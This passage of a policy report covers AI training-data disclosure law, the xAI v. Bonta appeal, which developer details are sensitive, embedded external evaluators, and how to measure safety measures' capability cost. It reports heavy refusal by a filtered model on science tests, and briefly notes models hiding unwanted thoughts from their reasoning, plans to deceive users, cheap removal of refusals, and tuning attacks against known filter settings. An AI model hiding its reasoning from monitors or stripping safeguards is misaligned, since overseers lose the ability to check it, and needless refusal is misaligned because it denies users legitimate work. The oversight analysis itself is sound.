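- **Strict scrutiny**, which xAI wants, would require a compelling state interest and a law closely fitted to it. Few laws survive this test.
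- **Intermediate scrutiny** requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary.
- **A more lenient test** applies to some purely factual disclosures about products. California wants the courts to use this one.

Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny because the summaries help people choose between AI products and so probably count as commercial speech. xAI had questioned whether the information had any value to consumers. Bernal replied that it "strains credulity" to suppose that no consumer could use it. A buyer might, for example, want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. Bernal still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but an injunction required xAI to show that it was likely to win.

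xAI also called the law unconstitutionally vague, since it leaves "dataset" undefined and its list of topics is not exhaustive. Bernal noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

### The appeal

xAI took the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. As MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises its opening brief, the state had defended the law only by appealing to "consumer curiosity". Bernal agreed that curiosity alone generally isn't enough, and then denied the injunction partly because the state might later prove something more. This is xAI's best argument, because under intermediate scrutiny the state has to justify the law.

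California answered in July that it was asking for factual information to help consumers compare products. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the brief, in which Bonta called this "classic commercial speech." Popular AI reports that the state also accused xAI of failing to name any trade secret it would have to publish. xAI replied that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

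Several groups filed briefs in support of the law. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), from the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, argues for relaxed review of laws that give people accurate information about products. AI researchers argued that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and test questions, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). These risks give the state a better reason to require disclosure than curiosity, although the present summaries are usually too general to expose any of these problems.

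At the hearing on November 18, 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. The question is difficult for the state because the law sets 12 topics as a minimum and doesn't limit how much detail officials can demand. As of November 28, the court had not published a decision. The disclosure duty remains in force, and Bernal has paused the case in the lower court until the appeal ends.

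The Ninth Circuit is only considering whether to grant xAI temporary relief, but its reasoning could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free-speech ruling could endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Such a ruling would bind federal courts in California but not in the other two states, which are in different circuits. A win for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten other laws less, partly because SB 53 permits redactions.

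### Three gaps between disclosure and its aims

Even if the courts uphold AB 2013, the summaries may not achieve much. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies in such laws.

Shen and colleagues call the first gap the specification gap, where the information a law requires is too vague for the law's purpose. A general description is enough to find out whether a model trained on any personal data, but people who want to know whether it trained on their own data need to be able to submit a name or a document and get a yes or no. Copyright holders need the same kind of search, but Shen and colleagues found no current law that requires it. To judge whether a dataset represents the population fairly, an auditor would need a large random sample or all of the data.

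The second is the enforcement gap, which arises when nobody makes companies publish their summaries or checks what they wrote. Shen and colleagues compare the summaries to US nutrition labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later abandoned these checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it secured only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

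AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty. The state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law, which has a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. A frank summary could help someone win a far more expensive copyright suit, so a company might rationally prefer to break the law. Shen and colleagues see no clear path to enforcement, which may be slightly too pessimistic. According to Popular AI, California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce AB 2013. The EU's fines of up to 3% of turnover are a much stronger incentive to publish, though they don't make the contents easier to check.

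Testing a model from outside doesn't reliably show whether a text was in its training data. A model can learn from a text without ever reproducing it, so a failed attempt to extract a passage doesn't show that the developer left it out. Liu and other researchers have also shown that a model can complete a passage word for word without having trained on it, by combining fragments it learned elsewhere. Courts can order a developer to open its data for inspection, but an inspector who searches for exact phrases will miss paraphrases and translations.

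Disclosures about training data can be doubtful even under court supervision. In September 2026, a federal judge in California questioned whether Meta had identified all the magazines it used for training, because it had listed only nine issues from a 17-year period. The judge called that "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

The third fallacy, the impact gap, is the assumption that developers will change their behaviour once they have to disclose it. Disclosure only has this effect if readers understand the summaries and can choose a better product. If every good model was trained on as much of the web as its developer could collect, customers who object have no alternative. Companies can also over-report. When US law made food companies declare sesame, more of them listed it as an ingredient, since they risked little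 by doing so. An AI developer can likewise state that its data may include copyrighted works and personal information, which is uninformative because it is true of nearly every large model.

### Choices that a list of sources leaves out

Orr, writing in October 2026, thinks even a complete list of training data would miss the most important decisions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on crawlers shows that such choices can favour older, well-linked websites in English. Orr argues that documentation makes the process look orderly after the fact, and so hides the points where a developer could have chosen differently.

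Filtering and weighting also shape a training set. Two developers could start from identical sources and produce very different training sets if one removed most medical forums as low quality and the other repeated them several times. Neither California nor the EU requires developers to disclose how they weight their sources, although OpenAI did so for GPT-3. Source weights and filtering rules would often be more useful for predicting a model's behavior than a longer list of domain names.

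Orr also wants to know why developers made these choices. Knowing the reasons would help outsiders challenge the choices, but reasons are even harder to check than lists, and a company can easily supply a respectable one afterwards. A detailed account of filtering and weighting would also be closer to a trade secret than anything in the present summaries, so it may be easier to require developers to give it to a regulator than to publish it.

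### Why imperfect summaries may still be worth having

Blankvoort and colleagues accept that the EU template has serious shortcomings but still consider it the best available chance to see what goes into the leading models. Its advantage over AB 2013 is its common format, which lets researchers compare companies field by field and shame the worst, as AIAL does with its grades. The Commission can also revise the template once it knows which fields companies give empty answers to.

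Most people will never read a summary, but intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits can explain the details to them. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosure rules for these intermediaries. A photographers' association, for example, could search the domain lists for its members' websites and then advise them whether to object or sue. Popular AI notes that even a California summary may give an individual illustrator a dataset to look up and a range of dates to check.

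A published summary also commits the developer to a public account of its training data. If a company denies using personal data and a lawsuit or whistleblower later shows that it did, the company must answer for the false statement as well as the original conduct. This deterrent works only when the summary makes claims specific enough to be proved false, such as which domains the data came from. A description like "more than 10 trillion tokens" from "publicly available sources" is too vague to be much of a deterrent.

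## Which details are sensitive, and who may see them

Developers usually justify vague disclosures by calling the missing details sensitive. They may mean that disclosure could help competitors, help rival states, expose them to lawsuits, weaken their security, or help people misuse their models. It matters which they mean, because a lawsuit mostly hurts the developer, while a stolen or misused model can hurt anyone. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) distinguishes information that malicious actors could use from commercially sensitive information, and gives compute and training details as examples of the commercial kind.

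### Helping competitors

A company that learns a rival's training method can skip the failed experiments behind it. The saving can be large. IBM, for example, spent as much on the search for good training settings as on the final pretraining run.

Published designs spread to other developers. DeepSeek described V3's architecture in December 2024, and about seven months later another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2, which has nearly the same architecture with more experts. The published design saved Moonshot only part of the work, because it still had to collect data, pay for compute and figure out much of the training.

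Secret methods spread too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It didn't publish the method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning, partly for competitive reasons. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 and explained how it had trained the model, which did about as well as o1 on a difficult mathematics competition. DeepSeek may have started work before o1 came out, but o1 at least confirmed that the approach was worth pursuing.

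If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a four-month lead reduces the compute a company needs by a factor of 6^(4/12), or about 1.8. That saves a lot of money for a company that spends billions on chips, but the advantage is temporary.

### Helping rival states

A foreign government can use the same technical details as a competitor, but the harm is greater if they help it gain military or cyber power. Legal promises of confidentiality also protect less against spies than against companies, and every office that holds a copy of the details gives spies another target.

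In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets to benefit China. Ding had copied files about Google's AI chips and the systems that link them into supercomputers. No current disclosure law requires such detailed information about hardware, so the case supports guarding a company's internal files more than it supports withholding a model's parameter count.

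Architecture probably matters less to China than methods that save compute, because Chinese developers publish good designs of their own. US export controls restrict the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, so a method that halves the compute a model needs may be worth more to them than to an American company with plenty of chips.

### Lawsuits and the Bartz settlement

In Bartz v. Anthropic, a small disclosure led to a very expensive settlement. The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Their complaint relied on Anthropic's acknowledgement that it had used the Pile, a public dataset that originally included nearly 200,000 pirated books. During the case, Anthropic had to hand over internal records showing that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, mostly from the online libraries LibGen and Pirate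 Library Mirror.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, and that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought. But fair use did not cover downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library. Alsup then let the three authors sue on behalf of the copyright owners of books from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, but not on behalf of owners whose books were only in the Pile. So Anthropic ended up paying for books that the disclosure that started the case had not revealed.

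US law normally sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For the roughly 482,000 works on the final list, that comes to between $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, about $3,100 per work, and agreed to destroy the pirated files.

Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that had bought every book would have had much less to fear from disclosure, but other judges may disagree. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors suing it had argued poorly, but he wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Even a developer that pirated nothing therefore takes some risk when it names its sources.

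Some opponents of disclosure laws raise this risk. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, objects that H.R. 8094 seems designed more to create "further avenues for litigation" than to increase transparency. More lawsuits are likely, but that is a weak reason for secrecy. When a developer pays authors whose books it pirated, they gain what it loses, which isn't true when a model is stolen. Confidential filing would protect the developer only partly, since a court can order it to produce the same documents.

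### Security and misuse

A disclosure weakens security if it helps someone break into a developer's systems, steal a model or avoid detection. The most sensitive details are where the developer stores its weights, who can access them and how it monitors its networks. Facts about a model's design help an attacker little. A parameter count indicates the size of the file a thief would have to copy, but anyone able to copy the file can already see its size. Google has argued that exact compute figures could help attackers, but no publicly known attack seems to have depended on such a figure.

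Disclosure helps misuse if it lets people get dangerous assistance from a model or build one that will provide it. The evidence is strongest for weights. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining the largest Llama 2 chat model so that it refused almost no harmful requests. Nobody has demonstrated a comparable danger from disclosing a parameter count or a list of training stages. Test results from a helpful-only model are more sensitive than those details but less sensitive than weights, since they can reveal what someone could do with the model without its refusals.

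### Size, architecture and compute

Outsiders can infer some design details of closed models, such as parameter count, though often with large errors. If a developer published the count, rivals could calculate its running costs and profit margins more accurately. But the number wouldn't help them much in building a better model, and it would be out of date once the developer released its next one.

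Developers have a weaker case for keeping architecture secret when some of their competitors publish it in full, as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot do. OpenAI has also done so for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Any company can therefore get a good architecture for free. Learning how Claude or GPT-6 is designed would teach it only what makes them better than the best public designs.

That difference could still be valuable. The companies that publish their architectures are mostly behind the frontier and want others to adopt their models. OpenAI did not publish the design of its flagship. But a developer that has invented an important new component could withhold just that component and say so. It doesn't need to hide that its model is a mixture-of-experts transformer, or how many parameters are active.

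Total compute reveals how efficiently a developer trains its models. A rival that sees an unexpectedly low figure learns that a better method exists, but not what it is. Even that is useful, as DeepSeek's experience with o1 suggests. Anthropic acknowledged that publishing its upper limit put it at a competitive disadvantage. But lawmakers and forecasters gain more than rivals do, because they otherwise rely on estimates that can be wrong by a factor of four or more.

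### Training data and methods

The harm to a developer from disclosing its data sources is mostly legal. Competitors crawl the same web and use many of the same public datasets, and xAI's trade-secret claim failed at first partly because the company didn't show that its data was distinctive. An unusual licensed source may be worth hiding for a while, since a rival could approach the same seller. Authors and people whose personal data is in the training set have the most to gain from a full list of sources.

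The data mixture is more sensitive because finding good proportions takes many training runs. A rival could copy the proportions without repeating those runs, although the proportions would be less useful if its own data were different. OpenAI published the proportions for GPT-3 without obvious damage, but it had few serious competitors in 2020. Downstream providers could learn something about a model's strengths from broad shares, such as the proportion of code or of each main language, without seeing the exact mixture.

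Critics of secrecy have a weaker case when they ask for the full training recipe: the order of the stages, the settings, the tasks used in reinforcement learning and the way the developer scores answers. Unpublished methods seem to explain much of the gap between companies with similar amounts of compute, and a complete recipe could save a rival months. Even Don Beyer, the lead sponsor of H.R. 8094, told Bloomberg Government that it wouldn't be fair to make companies give away "their secret sauce, their algorithm, their math." That view probably explains why the bill leaves out training methods.

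Some facts about training are important for safety but reveal little about the rest of the training. One is whether the developer penalized a model for unwanted thoughts in its written reasoning. If it did, the model may have learned to leave such thoughts out, and readers should trust the reasoning less. A developer can disclose this with a yes or no. It can also list its training stages and their goals, which the EU form already requires for officials, without publishing its settings.

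### Reasoning text, hazardous data, safeguards and weights

Raw reasoning text is valuable because other developers can train on it. DeepSeek used R1 to generate about 800,000 examples, most with full reasoning, and trained smaller models on them. This worked much better than having a small model develop its reasoning through reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition after training on R1's examples, while the same base model scored only 47% when DeepSeek gave it a long course of reinforcement learning instead.

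Outside assessors need to see a model's raw reasoning because it may contain a plan to deceive users that isn't visible in the model's answers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR raw reasoning from their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The danger to the developer depends on how much reasoning is published. A rival couldn't train a strong model on a few examples, but might be able to with millions.

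Some developers filter hazardous material out of their training data. A complete list of the documents they removed could work as a reading list for someone trying to build a weapon, even if every document were already public, because experts would have selected them. The list would also stay dangerous for years. Developers can still publish the categories they filtered, the share of data they removed and how often the filter wrongly removed harmless documents.

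Safeguard settings include the score at which a filter blocks a request and the signs of abuse that lead to a ban. Someone with an exact copy of the filter could try thousands of phrasings in private and send only the one that works. This advantage lasts until the developer changes the filter. Customers mainly need to know how often the safeguards fail and how often they block harmless requests.

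Weights are the most sensitive item because they contain the finished model, and a developer can't take them back after release. Researchers and small companies also benefit most from them. Whether to publish weights depends on what the model can do without its safeguards.

The last two columns of the table and the entries marked with an asterisk are judgements. The other entries follow from the evidence above, though none of them comes from a study that directly measured the harm of disclosure.

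| Detail | What a recipient gains beyond what is public or can be inferred | Who benefits from knowing | How long the advantage lasts | Widest suitable readership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parameter count** | A better estimate of running costs | Researchers, regulators, customers | Months | The public |
| **Architecture** | Little if the design is standard; more if it has a new component* | Researchers, regulators | Months to a year | The public for an outline; regulators and assessors for the rest |
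| **Total compute** | How efficient the developer is, but not why | Lawmakers, forecasters | Months | The public |
| **Data sources** | Grounds for lawsuits, and occasionally an unusual source | Copyright holders, people whose data is included, researchers | Years for lawsuits, months for competitors | The public for large sources; a search service for single works |
| **Data mixture** | The result of many experiments* | Researchers, downstream providers | One generation of models | The public for broad shares; regulators for exact weights |
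| **Training recipe** | Months of progress | Safety researchers, assessors | About four months for o1, perhaps longer for other methods | The public for stages and goals; assessors for the rest |
| **Raw reasoning text** | Material for training another model | Assessors who look for deception | Until the recipient has an equally good model | The public for examples; assessors for large amounts |
| **Lists of filtered hazardous data** | A guide to dangerous documents* | Assessors, safety researchers | Years | A few vetted specialists; the public for categories and amounts |
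| **Safeguard settings** | A way to prepare attacks in private* | Assessors | Until the settings change | Assessors; the public for error rates |
| **Weights** | The whole model, with safeguards that anyone can remove | Researchers, small developers | Until better models are freely available | The public if the unguarded model is safe enough; otherwise assessors on site |

### Confidential filings and redactions

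Developers can share many of these details without publishing them, for example by filing them confidentially with an official, as the EU's AI Office can require. Where no law requires sharing, the developer decides whether to do it. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic declined to give a UK House of Commons committee the unredacted version of METR's report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, again citing the risk of helping other developers.

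In a letter to Anthropic, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair accepts that the company can have good reasons to keep the material from the public, but asks for a confidential copy by December 11. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, but it would need to explain why Parliament is less trustworthy than METR's staff.

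Developers can also share a document with parts redacted. This works best if readers can tell what kind of information is missing, why the developer removed it and whether the conclusions depend on it. SB 53 requires developers to disclose the first two where possible. For its October assessment, METR could also disclose whether its findings relied heavily on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

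Redactions can vary greatly in importance. In its earlier report on the four companies, METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. For this review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each conclusion that relied on private evidence. In October, by contrast, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence.

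A summary can also mislead without containing a false statement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two. Publishing a rounded number would have revealed little about how Anthropic does its research.

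### Why assessors work inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since a company may already have used the model internally for months. The problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which evaluators can't learn by questioning the model.

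Evaluators working inside a company can see these details. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and banning evaluators from working at two labs at once. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that a lab's most valuable secrets can also be the evidence needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments over redactions.

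The fear of leaks is reasonable, but evaluators can reduce the risk without letting the developer control their conclusions. METR (2026) says it lets only staff working on an evaluation see the model's output, uses codenames such as "playful-panda" for unreleased models, and keeps a separate private copy of the code for each evaluation.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies still wanted strict control over publication until at least October 5. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they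 learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. Stan adds that, according to one contract Reuters saw, the labs already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, so some developers seem willing to accept much less control.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements compared

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, 2026, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. The table combines terms from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

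| Arrangement | Access | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic and METR** | Six people with company equipment and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it builds them | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what belongs in them |
| **OpenAI and Apollo Research** | Six people; selected models, checkpoints, training data, records of training interventions and monitoring systems | Four months on whether models work against their developer and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
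| **OpenAI and Goodfire** | The internal activity of models | Monitoring and debugging training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
| **OpenAI and METR** | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring may follow | OpenAI's general rules on redaction and delay |
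| **OpenAI and Transluce** | A few models, at least one of them unreleased, with raw reasoning; selected tests and many transcripts | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Redactions allowed; no published results on internal-only models |

METR has broader access at Anthropic than any of the four organizations has at OpenAI. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz calls the four good choices but considers the program a retreat from chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-like access. He also compares Goodfire's role to contract work, which seems fair, since Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

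Broad access doesn't guarantee that the public will learn more, as Anthropic's October redactions show. Anthropic and OpenAI each have much of the power to decide what counts as confidential, which is a conflict of interest when a damaging fact is also commercially valuable. Apollo's rule against redacting findings merely because they are unfavorable helps, but OpenAI can still ask to remove the evidence behind such a finding. OpenAI can also request publication delays, a power that EconoTimes' account of the METR terms doesn't mention for Anthropic.

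OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has a useful safeguard that other developers could copy. The Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, receives the complete report, so the company's managers can't hide a finding from everyone with authority over them. Transluce can take disputes to the committee, and must publicly report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. The ban on results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, though, since those models may be more capable than any the public can use.

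Conversations with employees are another weak point. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before speaking substantively with them. Apollo can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, but one with a complaint may not want Apollo to make that request. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but also lets it block a true statement that Apollo can't otherwise prove. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

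Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called the right to explain the pilot's limitations publicly an essential part of the agreement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users. Without the right to explain this, Apollo might have published an inconclusive report that readers could mistake for a reassuring one.

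Funding is also unsettled. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the compute, equipment and workspace. Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Like OpenAI, Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standards for embedded evaluators. It plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support these evaluators, including their funding and independence.

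None of the scopes announced so far includes measuring how much safety interventions reduce capabilities. Apollo's access to checkpoints and records of training interventions would give it part of what it needs to measure this, so the omission may reflect priorities more than secrecy.

### The unpublished White House framework

The US government is in a dispute over the secrecy of its rules for reviewing models. President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for government review of certain powerful models before release, and officials completed it on August 1, 2026. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House didn't publish the framework but previewed it to selected technology companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for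 Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to release the framework.

The coalition argues that secrecy favors the largest companies. A company that knows how the government will test its model can prepare the right evidence and fix problems early. Other developers have to guess what the tests involve, or find out during a review that could delay their release. Since the framework is voluntary, a small developer can ignore it for now, but ignoring it gets harder if customers or government agencies start to expect a review.

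The government may have good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because developers could train their models to pass particular questions, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities could help an attacker. These reasons don't apply to facts such as which models the government reviews, how long a review takes, what information a developer must submit and who can see it. Developers also need to know how the government will protect their secrets before they can sensibly decide whether to hand them over. Sharing the framework with a few companies is a poor way to stop developers from preparing for the tests, because those companies are likely to build many of the models under review.

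## How to measure the effect of safety measures on capability

The capability cost of a safety intervention is the difference between two models' scores on the same tests, one without the intervention and one with it:

capability cost = comparison model's score − safer model's score

If the comparison model scores 80% and the safer model scores 78.5%, the capability loss is 1.5 percentage points. The loss is negative if the safer model scores higher.

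The two models also need the same prompts, tools and amount of reasoning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Jerry Kaplan, 2026) shows that a small model trained on harmful advice still behaved almost normally when it reasoned before answering, but much worse with reasoning switched off. A loss of ability might also show up in only one of these settings, so a developer should test the models both with and without reasoning.

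### Four possible comparison models

A developer could use the pretrained model, before any post-training, as the baseline. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment tax this way, as the pretrained model's score minus the safe model's. But post-training also teaches the model to follow instructions, which raises many test scores and can make the tax look negative. If another part of post-training weakens the model, the developer would wrongly attribute that loss to safety training.

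Sun and colleagues started their experiments with versions of Llama and Qwen that could already follow instructions. This makes the comparison fairer, but those versions already had some safety training, so the result is the capability lost by adding more. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that poor data, badly chosen training settings and the choice of tests can also contribute to the measured loss.

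A helpful-only model has already learned to follow instructions, so it is much closer to the released model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits at least two developers with testing helpful-only models for dangerous capabilities. But a developer may train its helpful-only model separately, with different data and less care, since no customer will use it. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of any safety intervention that both models share. For example, if the developer removed virology papers from the pretraining data for both models, comparing them won't show how much capability they lost as a result.

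Outsiders usually have neither of these models. If a model's weights are open, outsiders can alter the model so that it no longer refuses requests, and use the altered version for comparison. The alteration may damage the model, which would lower the comparison score and make the safety measures seem to reduce capability less than they do. The alteration also can't restore knowledge that the model lost, or never gained, because of other safety measures.

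The best way to measure a safety measure's effect is to compare the model with one trained in exactly the same way except for that measure. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained two versions on the same 60,000 examples in several languages, then trained one on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary instructions.

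A developer training a twin without the safety data must still decide what, if anything, to use instead. Yoon and colleagues used ordinary instructions, which kept the amount of training equal, but their twin may have gained something from the extra practice. Without a replacement, the safer model would have had more training than its twin. The sensible choice is whatever the developer would have done if it hadn't needed the intervention.

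Yoon and colleagues also estimated the capability loss from safety measures in four larger open models by removing their refusals. Within the Qwen3 family, both methods gave a larger loss in English than in the other languages, but the loss in Chinese was 1.8 points smaller than in English by one method and 16.4 points smaller by the other. The models differed in size, and the released one had probably had more safety training in Chinese, so the gap doesn't show which method is wrong, only that a result from one pair of models may not hold for another.

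| Comparison model | What else differs from the safer model | Likely error | Expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretrained model** | All of post-training | Often makes the cost look too low, or negative | None, since the developer already has it |
| **Helpful-only model** | Data and care in post-training | Either direction; misses interventions that both models share | Low if the developer already has one |
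| **Released model with refusals removed** | Damage from the alteration | Usually makes the cost look too low | Low, but outsiders need open weights |
| **Twin** | Only chance differences between training runs | Small, with enough runs | From almost nothing to a second pretraining run |

The cost of producing a twin model without the safety measure depends on when the measure acts. For a filter on inputs or outputs, the twin is the same model with the filter off. Anthropic had such a pair in June 2026. According to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), the public Claude Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with additional guardrails. But outsiders couldn't compare the two, because Anthropic hadn't released Mythos 5 to the public.

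For safety training, the developer can start the twin from the last checkpoint before that training and repeat only the later stages. Repeating them would have added little to the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, because post-training took only a tiny share of the total. It takes much more compute for a model with long reinforcement learning.

Measuring the effect of a filter on pretraining data takes the most compute, because an otherwise identical model without the filter needs its own pretraining run, which can take months for a frontier model. Researchers therefore mostly study such filters on small models and have to assume that a large model would lose about as much capability.

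### Refusing and being less able

A safer model can lose points by refusing questions or by answering them less well. Suppose it refuses a share *r* of the questions, and the test scores each refusal as zero. Then:

capability cost = *r* × *A* + (1 − *r*) × *D*

Here *A* is the comparison model's accuracy on the questions that the safer model refuses, and *D* is the fall in accuracy on the other questions.

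For example, a model with safety measures might refuse 2% of the questions on a test, of which the comparison model gets 70% right. On the rest, the comparison model gets 80% right and the model with safety measures gets 79.5%. Refusals then lower the overall score by 0.02 × 70 = 1.4 points, and less accurate answers lower it by 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49 points, for a total of 1.89 points.

About three quarters of this loss comes from refusals, which a developer may be able to reduce by adjusting a filter or retraining the model on harmless questions it refuses. The other 0.49 points are harder to recover because the model has become slightly worse at the tasks themselves.

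Some tests count only the questions that a model attempts. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* does this for SimpleQA, a set of 4,000 factual questions. In the illustration, the safer model gets 79.5% of attempted questions right, while the comparison model gets 79.8% of all questions right. This apparent loss of 0.3 points is smaller than the true loss of 0.5 points on the questions both models answered, because the safer model skipped questions that were harder than average. Comparing the two models on the same questions avoids this error.

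Many products don't leave the user with a refusal. When a filter stops a request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model can answer instead. The formula then becomes:

capability cost = *r* × (*A* − *F*) + (1 − *r*) × *D*

*F* is the fallback model's accuracy on the questions it takes over. If the fallback model gets 65% of them right, the loss in the illustration shrinks from 1.89 points to 0.59.

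A model's score can change greatly depending on how refusals are counted. *Claude Fable 5*, by the model-testing company Vals AI, explains that the company ran Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback because Fable 5 refused so many questions about biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure.

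The 37.6-point difference consists of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the test. If Opus 4.8 got 90% of the refused questions right, Fable 5 refused about 42% of the test and got about 95% right on the questions it answered. Its 55.56% score is therefore low because the filter is strict, even though the model is very capable.

The same calculation gives a smaller drop for a newer model. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that counting fallback-assisted tasks as failures lowers the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 85.02% to 79.03%. Of the 267 tasks, 23 were fallback-assisted. The drop equals 16 tasks, so 16 of those 23 succeeded despite the interruption.

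Counting refusals as failures shows what a customer gets without a fallback, and including the fallback shows what they get with one. Neither score measures how much the filters reduce the model's capability, which would require running the same tests on the model without them.

The share of tasks a model refuses also varies. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of one set of biology tasks when it ran inside one agent program and 16.8% inside another. Developers also revise their filters, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes one such revision. A refusal rate is therefore valid only for the date, test and software setup used to measure it.

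### Choosing questions that involve the safeguard

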